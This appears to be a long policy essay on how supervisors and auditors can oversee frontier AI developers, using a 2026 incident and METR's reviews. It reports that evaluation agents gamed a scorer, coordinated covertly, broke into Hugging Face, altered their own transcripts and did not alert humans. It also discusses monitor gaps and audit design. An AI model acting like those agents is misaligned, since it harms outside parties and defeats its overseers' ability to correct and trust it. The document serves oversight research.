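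Someone testing Claude through an API could not have found these faults, because they were in Anthropic's internal systems rather than in the model. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of those systems. Even with internal access, one person could not examine everything in three weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks with an automatic scorer, and started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

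On 8 July, some of the agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other through an internal OpenAI system. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, shared discoveries and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Most of this effort went into fooling the scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

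On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 took part in the attack, and they reached private databases and code. Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down but could not establish what. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

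OpenAI had seen an earlier warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the same internal system and used it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages through the new copy by the following afternoon.

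The investigators used transcripts to help work out why the agents behaved this way. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few refrained. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

Outsiders could not have learned this by testing OpenAI's public models. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, but for the test OpenAI had turned off its usual filters against hacking. The attack also depended on many agents working together through a system that outside testers could not access.

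METR has set out the access that independent researchers would need to investigate such an incident thoroughly, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI had only some of it:

| Access needed for a full investigation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the research model and said its own researchers could not use it either |
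| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were outside the scope |

Without the research model, the investigators could not rerun the situation with one thing changed. They could show how the impossible tasks led agents to cheat and then to work together, but not whether the attack would have happened without those tasks.

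### Checking for missing records

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 others and, late on the final day, a copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much of the attack the transcripts covered.

They tested this on their second visit by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and searching their transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the agents behind only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later found the agents behind six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

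OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked six to a likely author, and could not explain one. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, covering a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Most of the remaining activity was missing because agents' environments had reset or their transcripts ended early.

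The 93% figure is based on only 100 messages, so allowing for chance alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 86% and 97%. Even so, the second set of transcripts was clearly far more complete than the first. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have described the attack using less than half of the evidence.

Auditors could use the same check wherever two sets of records cover the same activity, by taking a random sample from one and looking it up in the other. The check can't reveal activity missing from both. At OpenAI, agents also communicated in other places, though the investigators believe this was a small part of the total.

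Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made the record of a command or its result differ from what had happened. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages or rewritten old transcripts, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. A developer can reduce this risk by copying its logs, as agents work, to a system the agents cannot change.

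### Reading the records with AI

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If they averaged 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 160 years to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the model free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the assumed average transcript length, that would cut one pass through the transcripts from nearly three hours to about 16 minutes. The investigators ran 12 such passes on their final set, each to find a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face.

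The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered records, but a later search and follow-up work found at least 96 cases. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output of several searches.

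GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators considered whether it might mislead them on purpose. They saw no sign of this but were not confident they would have noticed.

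These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The number of agents on the message board is fairly reliable, because it comes largely from a simple text search that people can check. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack depends more on the model's judgement. The least reliable conclusions are those that a behaviour, such as agents trying to hide from people, was rare or absent, because every case the model missed would make the behaviour look rarer. Wijk and colleagues say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

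Future auditors could estimate how much their AI tools miss by having people read a random sample of the excerpts that the AI had marked as harmless. If people read 300 and found no problems, the auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such excerpts contained one. This would work only if each excerpt included enough context for readers to understand it. Wijk and colleagues often found short passages hard to interpret, and at first mistook part of an agent's name for a phase of a project. Auditors could also use a model from another company, though the developer might not want a competitor's model to process its transcripts.

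### Writing findings and testing fixes

For each finding, the auditors should describe the weakness, the evidence for it, the harm it could cause and how certain they are. They should also state what the developer needs to change and by when. The auditors normally show the developer a draft so that it can correct errors and point out sensitive details.

At OpenAI, this stage also produced more evidence. After each of their first two visits, the investigators submitted a draft report and stated that their data might be incomplete, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back. If they had left out this limitation, OpenAI would have had less reason to provide the missing transcripts. The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after they started.

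Someone with enough authority also has to act on the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee responsible for the response and taking serious or unresolved problems to the board. If the board also failed to act, the auditors could go to a government body. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no such process. Anthropic quickly fixed some of the problems, but METR could not have required it to, as a bank supervisor could.

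After a developer fixes a weakness, the auditors should repeat the test that exposed it, then try variations. The developer may have blocked one attack but left a similar one possible, or created a new fault during the repair. Neither engagement seems to have included this step. METR reported that Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities but did not report any later test of the patches. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover the company's fixes.

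Rein left Anthropic with material for further tests, including examples of agents carrying out hidden attacks and his set of good and bad attack ideas. The company could run these tests whenever it changed its monitors or adopted a new model. As with tests of models, auditors should keep some attacks secret so the company cannot tune its monitors to them.

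## How reports and audits can direct and check each other

A supervisor can use regular data from an AI developer to decide when to send auditors and what they should examine. The auditors check whether the data are accurate, and the supervisor uses their findings to change what the developer has to report. Bank supervisors already do much of this. They use off-site models to decide when to bring an examination forward, and their examiners make the bank correct its accounts.

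### One turn of the loop

METR's work at Anthropic shows what auditors can contribute. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent, and changing a single setting could remove the label. The monitoring also missed all calls to subagents, which are helpers that another agent starts.

Suppose a developer with the same faults sends a supervisor a weekly figure for the share of labelled coding sessions it monitors, and the figure stays close to 100%. But the supervisor notices that agents' computing use has doubled while sessions have risen by only a tenth, and sends auditors to find out why. They discover the unmonitored subagents. From then on, the developer has to count every agent it launches, whatever its label, and report subagents separately. The next auditors test whether the new count is accurate.

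Auditors should test reported numbers against the developer's original logs. They can trace a sample of reported incidents back to the logs, which would expose invented or misdescribed events. They should also pick a sample of incidents from the logs and check that each one reached the supervisor, because only this would expose omissions. The supervisor should drop reporting requirements that auditors find useless, or the list will grow until nobody reads the reports properly.

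### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a software change stops a monitor from seeing some agents. If the fault appears at a random time and auditors come every *T* months, it waits *T*/2 months for the next audit on average, and *T* months at most. Auditors may also miss it. If they have a probability *p* of finding it on each visit, every miss adds another *T* months, so

average wait = *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

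This assumes that each visit gives auditors an independent chance to find the fault. If they repeat the same tests, they will probably miss the same things, so finding the fault could take longer.

An audit may also come too late to examine a model before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a scheduled audit would fall within a period of exactly six weeks.

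| Audits | Average wait if auditors always find the fault | Average wait if they find it half the time | Chance of an audit within a given six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6 months | 18 months | 12% |
| Every quarter | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 46% |
| Every month | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 100% |

An event-triggered audit that starts two weeks after the event would be as quick as monthly audits, at much lower cost, but only for faults that set off a trigger. The rest have to wait for a scheduled visit. If triggers catch a share *q* of faults and auditors arrive *D* months after each trigger, then

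average wait = *q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × *T*/2

With annual audits, a two-week delay and triggers that catch 60% of faults, the average wait is 2.7 months. Quarterly audits without triggers would shorten it to 1.5 months. Annual audits could match that only if triggers caught about 82% of faults, so a supervisor with untested triggers should keep its scheduled audits frequent.

### Deriving the interval from the speed of harm

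Whether a wait of 1.5 months is acceptable depends on how quickly the fault could cause serious harm. If harm could follow *H* weeks after the fault appears, and the auditors and developer need *R* weeks to find and repair it, then audits are certain to be in time only if

*T* ≤ *H* − *R*

and only if the auditors do not miss the fault. The IAEA's timeliness goals rest on similar reasoning about how long a state would need to make weapon parts.

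For example, a developer might let its agents change training code. Suppose experts judge that a misaligned agent would need at least ten weeks to plant a lasting weakness in the next model, and that an audit and repair take three weeks. Auditors would then need to come at least every seven weeks. Quarterly audits would come in time for only 54% of such attempts (7/13), and annual audits for 13% (7/52).

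Nobody has reliable estimates of *H* for AI. The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence, because OpenAI has published a chronology of the events that led up to it:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Days before the breach on 11 July | Chance of a quarterly audit in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents in training had exploited an internal package server to reach the internet | 46 | 51% |
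| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | 14 | 15% |
| 8 July | Agents in the hacking tests reached the internet | 3 | 3% |

The problem became a break-in within three days, too quickly for any audit schedule to deal with it. Only automatic monitoring with an immediate response could have stopped it at that stage. Auditors would have had a better chance in May and June, when agents were using the package server to leave each other messages. The research model that led the attack was in training at the time. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems it was not supposed to use, and that this behaviour became more common during one of its training runs.

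It therefore makes sense to set the audit interval by how quickly bad tendencies and weak controls develop, and to rely on software to deal with attacks that unfold in hours or days. Auditors then need to make sure that the software works.

### Making concealment a bad bet

A developer may also hide a problem deliberately. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if

chance of an audit × chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding the problem

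Suppose a developer could save $5 million by leaving its monitors off during a series of experiments. If it has a 50% chance of being audited, and an audit has a 40% chance of revealing this, the penalty must exceed $25 million to deter it. If an audit were certain, the penalty would only have to exceed $12.5 million.

If the chance of an audit depends entirely on the developer's own figures, a developer that falsifies them well will almost never be audited, so no realistic penalty will deter it. This is another reason to hold some audits at random.

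A supervisor could penalize a developer by delaying a release instead of imposing a fine, and an incident can itself be expensive. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a voluntary audit, though, the developer risks little more than its reputation.

Reporting a problem also has to cost the developer less than hiding it. In the example, hiding the problem carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 × $25 million, or $5 million. If reporting it leads to $2 million of extra audits and delay, reporting costs less, unless the supervisor imposes the same $25 million penalty on companies that report themselves. This calculation applies best to deliberate cheating. Most of the known failures of 2026 look more like accidents, for which the threat of a penalty can only encourage companies to take more care.

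### The cost of false alarms

Every trigger will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a supervisor checks ten indicators at each of five developers every week, which gives 2,600 readings a year. Suppose also that ten of these readings coincide with a real fault, and seven of those set off an alarm. If an indicator crosses its threshold 2% of the time when nothing is wrong, there will be about 52 false alarms. Only about 12% of alarms will then be genuine, even though each indicator seems fairly accurate.

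Auditing all 59 alarms would cost $17.7 million a year at $300,000 per audit, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit. The supervisor could instead begin with a written question about each alarm. If developers can satisfactorily explain 90% of the false alarms and explain away 10% of the real faults, about 12 alarms will remain, more than half of them genuine. Auditing those would cost about $3.5 million and still reach roughly six of the seven faults that the indicators caught.

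Staff who have dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm too quickly. The supervisor could raise the thresholds to get fewer alarms, but it would then miss more real faults and would not know how many until auditors or an incident uncovered them.

### Checking a claim about monitoring

Suppose that in June 2026 a supervisor had sent auditors to check OpenAI's claim that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic went unmonitored.

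They would first ask what the company counted as traffic. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had historically focused on internal coding rather than research work. The 0.1% figure therefore probably described coding agents and may have been accurate for them. The company could have published it in good faith while leaving out a large and unusually dangerous group, the agents in its hacking tests.

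Next, the auditors would test the figure for the agents it did cover. They could take the company's list of agent sessions, choose *n* at random and check that the monitor had examined each one. If the true unmonitored share is *r*, the chance that they find no unmonitored session is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the auditors find no exceptions in a sample of *n* sessions, they can say with 95% confidence that the true share of sessions with exceptions is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the share is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 sessions. To allow for one exception, they need about 4,700, and for two about 6,300. Before sampling, they should set the sample size and the number of exceptions they will accept, because adding sessions until the result looks good would make the test too easy to pass.

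Software could compare the whole list with the monitor's log fairly quickly. The auditors would still need a sample for slower checks, such as whether the monitor received the complete session.

A low overall rate can also hide a gap concentrated in a few high-risk agents. If a company runs a million sessions a week, 0.1% is 1,000 sessions, and those could include every agent with access to model weights. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain only about three of those 1,000. The auditors should draw a separate sample from each group of high-risk agents, or check the whole group if it is small.

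A sample drawn from the list, however large, cannot reveal sessions missing from it. Suppose the list contains one million coding sessions, all monitored, and the company also runs 50,000 evaluation agents that are neither monitored nor on the list. The auditors could check all million sessions without finding an exception, yet the true unmonitored share would be 50,000 out of 1,050,000, or 4.8%, which is 48 times the maximum the company claimed.

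The auditors need a count from another source to find the missing agents. OpenAI ran its research agents in containers, isolated software environments that a central service created for each run. That service's records could provide the second count. If the service had started 1,050,000 containers in a week with one million listed sessions, the auditors would ask what the other 50,000 were doing. The two counts would rarely match exactly, since some containers might be restarts or have no agent in them.

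The auditors could also compare the computing power used by the listed sessions with the developer's total use or its cloud bill. This would probably have worked well for the hacking tests, because OpenAI gave some of those agents far more computing power for reasoning than its public products allow. But the check is crude, because if the records agree only to within 2%, about 21,000 sessions of average size could be missing from the list. The comparison could reveal that an entire testing programme had been omitted, but it could never confirm a claim of 0.1%. Charnock and colleagues note METR's finding that developers vary in how carefully they track internal computing use, so the margin may be wider at some companies.

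The auditors should check who could have altered these records. During the hacking tests, two agents took full control of the virtual machines hosting their sandboxes. A bill kept by a separate cloud company is harder for an agent to change than a log on those machines.

The supervisor would then require OpenAI to report coverage separately for coding, training, evaluations and other work, instead of as one percentage, along with the number of containers started for each. OpenAI says it now aims to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools. Charnock and colleagues describe OpenAI's new requirement for training and evaluations as applying to "sufficiently capable models", so the company should also list the models it considers too weak to need monitoring.

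The next audit could also test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Auditors could run the stored transcripts through the system in the order the agents produced them and note when it raises the first serious alert. They should also run a large set of ordinary transcripts, because a system that raised alerts constantly would pass the first test.

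### Triggers and responses

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. When the security tool raised its alert on 27 June, staff investigated and traced the scanning to a hacking test. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

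OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff who respond to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could test this rule by setting off a realistic alert at an awkward hour and timing the response.

A supervisor could agree on triggers and responses with developers in advance, much as the NRC does in its Action Matrix. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, wider access to tools, a change to monitoring, a serious incident or evidence that a safeguard has failed. The table below is only an illustration, and its thresholds are guesses that a supervisor would have to adjust after seeing how often they produced false alarms.

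| Trigger | First response | If the explanation is inadequate or the problem is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers less than 99% of any group of agents for a day | Developer explains within two working days | Auditors trace the missing sessions within a week |
| Agents launched and sessions listed differ by more than 2% | Developer reconciles the two counts within a week | Auditors inspect launch and billing records on site |
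| A much more capable model enters internal use | Developer sends test results and permissions beforehand | Auditors test the monitors against the new model before its use widens |
| Agents gain access to the internet, training code or model weights | Developer gives notice and reasons before the change | Auditors test the sandbox; developer withdraws the access until it passes |
| Human review of training-code changes falls by 10 percentage points in a week | Developer explains and supplies 50 unreviewed changes chosen at random | Auditors review the training process |
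| Agents typically work unsupervised for days, where they previously worked for hours | Supervisor calls the research and security leads | Auditors review permissions and how quickly staff could intervene |
| An agent gets past a security barrier | Developer pauses the work and reports within 24 hours | Independent investigation begins within three days; work restarts only with the supervisor's agreement |
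| A data feed stops, or someone has altered its records | Developer restores the feed and preserves copies within a day | Auditors arrive unannounced |

Several small warnings in the same area should count together. A slight fall in monitoring may be harmless, but it is more worrying if agents also gain access to training code that week. After the developer fixes a problem, normal oversight should resume only once auditors have repeated the failed test.

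A trigger can fail because of how a developer calculates the indicator. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the average share of internal computing, over the previous month, that goes to running the models used for sensitive work such as AI research. Suppose the share is 20% for 27 days and then jumps to 60% for the last three. The monthly average is 24%, which might not set off the trigger. A trigger therefore needs daily figures, though the average is still useful for following a trend.

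The rule on security barriers would have applied by 26 May, because agents in training had reached the internet without permission by then. An OpenAI team noticed this at around the same time. Investigators could have started work about six weeks before the breach. After agents gained administrator access to the package server, the same rule would have required a supervisor's agreement before the tests resumed on 7 July.

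Such a rule is easy to design with hindsight. Agents probe their surroundings often, and a rule triggered by every attempt would overwhelm the supervisor. On 8 May, for example, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. That attempt would not trigger the rule in the table, though the developer could still report the weekly number of such attempts.

The wording of a trigger also determines who has to notice an event before it must be reported. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or how significant it was. A duty to report what those leaders considered serious would have produced no report. The duty should begin when any employee or monitoring system records the event.

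### When the developer does not send the notice

Triggers depend on the developer reporting that an event has occurred. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that many of these events are visible only inside the company, and that the two sides may disagree about whether one has occurred. A developer might hide an event or not know about it, as in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect the breach to its own agents. A supervisor can reduce this reliance on the developer in several ways, but none removes it.

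It could send auditors without warning. If they make *k* visits at random times in a year, the chance that at least one falls within a problem lasting *L* days is

1 − (1 − *L*/365)ᵏ

Four random visits a year would have had a 42% chance of at least one falling in the 46 days between 26 May and the breach, and 12 would have had an 80% chance. Four evenly spaced visits do slightly better, at about 50%, if the problem arises by accident. But a developer that knows the dates can suspend a forbidden practice before each visit, which leaves almost no chance of catching it. A supervisor worried about both accidents and cheating could keep some scheduled visits and add random ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that unannounced visits can be disruptive, since a developer may have to pause or change a large training run.

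Staff could report directly to the supervisor. They often know about a problem before the company's leaders do, as the OpenAI team did in May. If ten people know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance at least one will. The true chance may be lower, because people who work together often share the same fears and assumptions. Visits may also help, since Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell auditors things in informal conversation that they have not raised through official channels or with their managers.

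Cloud companies could send the supervisor their own records of how much computing power each developer uses, which would make it much harder for a developer to hide a large training run. However, these records would show little about what the chips were doing and nothing about a change in an agent's permissions. They also wouldn't cover data centres that developers run themselves, for which a supervisor might need records from chip suppliers or electricity companies.

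Companies that suffer an attack can also supply information. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A supervisor that had received Hugging Face's technical evidence could have asked every major developer that day to search its network logs for matching traffic.

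## Whether hidden training and evaluation data can be verified

An AI developer may be opaque because it refuses to share relevant data, because nobody recorded the data, or because nobody yet knows how to interpret them. Giving auditors access helps with the first problem, but it cannot recover data that were never recorded, and people with full access can still disagree about what the data mean.

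### Withheld, missing and ambiguous data

People given inside access have repeatedly found weaknesses that outsiders could hardly have found. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Missing records are a harder problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not read the missing parts of transcripts that ended early, whatever access OpenAI gave them. Often the records lack a comparison. To find out how much AI speeds up research, an overseer would want to know how fast the same people would have worked without it, but companies rarely measure this. In a spring survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools had doubled the value of their work. They put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but they were relying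 on memory. An overseer can require a company to start measuring now, but this won't provide measurements for earlier periods.

Other data are available but ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents had therefore more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Access to the code would help these researchers only if they used it to test that assumption, for example by having programmers grade old and new samples without knowing which was which.

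### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Withheld, missing and ambiguous data complicated METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress over the next 12 months.

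The answers matter because a model that speeds up research brings forward its own successor, and the company then has less time to check each model before using it to build the next. Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

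METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see:

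- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- historical data on the efficiency of training and the computing power used;
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents;
- documents on research that agents had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed at the company about measuring the acceleration. The researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also made METR rely on Anthropic's own staff to help it understand the evidence.

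The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The public version of the assessment contains these main pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | Growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 |
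| The same index with all developers' models | 1.4 times as fast | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests |
| Training compute | Its growth did not speed up | Rules out only one explanation |
| Informal staff polls on Slack | Users of the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive | Staff answered with little effort, and personal productivity differs from company progress |
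| Interviews | AI mostly assists researchers rather than working alone | METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution.

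METR found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress over the following year. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What readers can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

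Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster. The second concern is a serious reason for the redactions, and anyone worried about faster AI development should share it.

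Readers can still see the benchmark trend, judge whether METR's conclusions fit it, and test the released models themselves. But thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on newer models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Readers also cannot follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, or the analysis of bottlenecks.

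METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The redactions also made the evidence harder to interpret correctly. A researcher with a different background may notice an explanation for ambiguous data that the first team missed, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic could look for one. A second group with access to the full report could look for alternative explanations without publishing it. The blogger suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

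METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found a difference between them. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

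Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97. But Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards at a factor of two, so readers needed to know that it was close to that threshold. After reading METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

Redaction need not be this extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had marked every redaction important to its conclusions. The subject probably required less secrecy, since a company can discuss whether its agents might misbehave without revealing how it trains better models, whereas explaining why its research has sped up is likely to reveal that.

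### Why people with access were uncertain

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Some of this uncertainty is visible in the public evidence. Staff said that AI made them 12 times as productive, while the company seemed to be progressing only about twice as fast. Both could be true. Suppose half of the time needed to develop a model goes to work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half to experiments that take as long as before. Then

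overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The result depends heavily on the share of work that AI speeds up. If it were 80% instead of half, the overall speed-up would be 3.75. A company's time records may not show which tasks held up a new model, because people work on many things at once and a delay in one experiment may not delay the model. Staff may also have overestimated their own productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

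The apparent acceleration also depends on the starting point. METR noted that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was a recovery. AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it could overstate progress on broader research work. It could also understate progress, since real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

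More data alone would not settle these questions. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable research tasks to teams with and without AI, which would measure AI's effect on those tasks fairly well. The test would be expensive and would not show how much AI sped up the whole company. To get a reliable answer in 2028, an overseer would need to agree on the measurements with developers well beforehand.

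### METR's earlier reviews

METR had also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assessed its own models. In these reviews, METR could say whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, which is a narrower task than investigating the question from scratch.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report, interviewed staff, and gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of questions to confirm assumptions on which its conclusion depended. METR agreed that the risk was low and considered the relatively small redactions reasonable. Its criticism also led to improvements. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine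 minor and three significant ones. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers had to trust its account of them.

For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it criticised several of the supporting arguments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

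METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

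METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public reports since the model's release that it had automated a key area of research. Without this additional evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

METR's confidence in both reviews of Opus 4.6 came partly from public experience with the model. If a company uses a model only internally, an auditor would have to rely on the company's transcripts and incident records instead. That makes it more important to know that those records are complete and unaltered.

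### Methods for checking particular claims

Auditors can check records with several technical methods. Each can settle a fairly narrow claim, and the ones that need the fewest resources work only if the developer starts using them before anyone suspects a problem.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running evaluations | Whether a checkpoint gives roughly the reported score | Computing power; keeping old models usable | Usable now |
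| Sampling training environments | Roughly how common a fault is among the listed environments | Expert time | Sampling is standard; judging environments is less so |
| Cryptographic commitments | That the developer has not changed a file since a given date | Very low | The cryptography is mature |
| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody has edited or removed a record since logging | Low | Mature in other industries |
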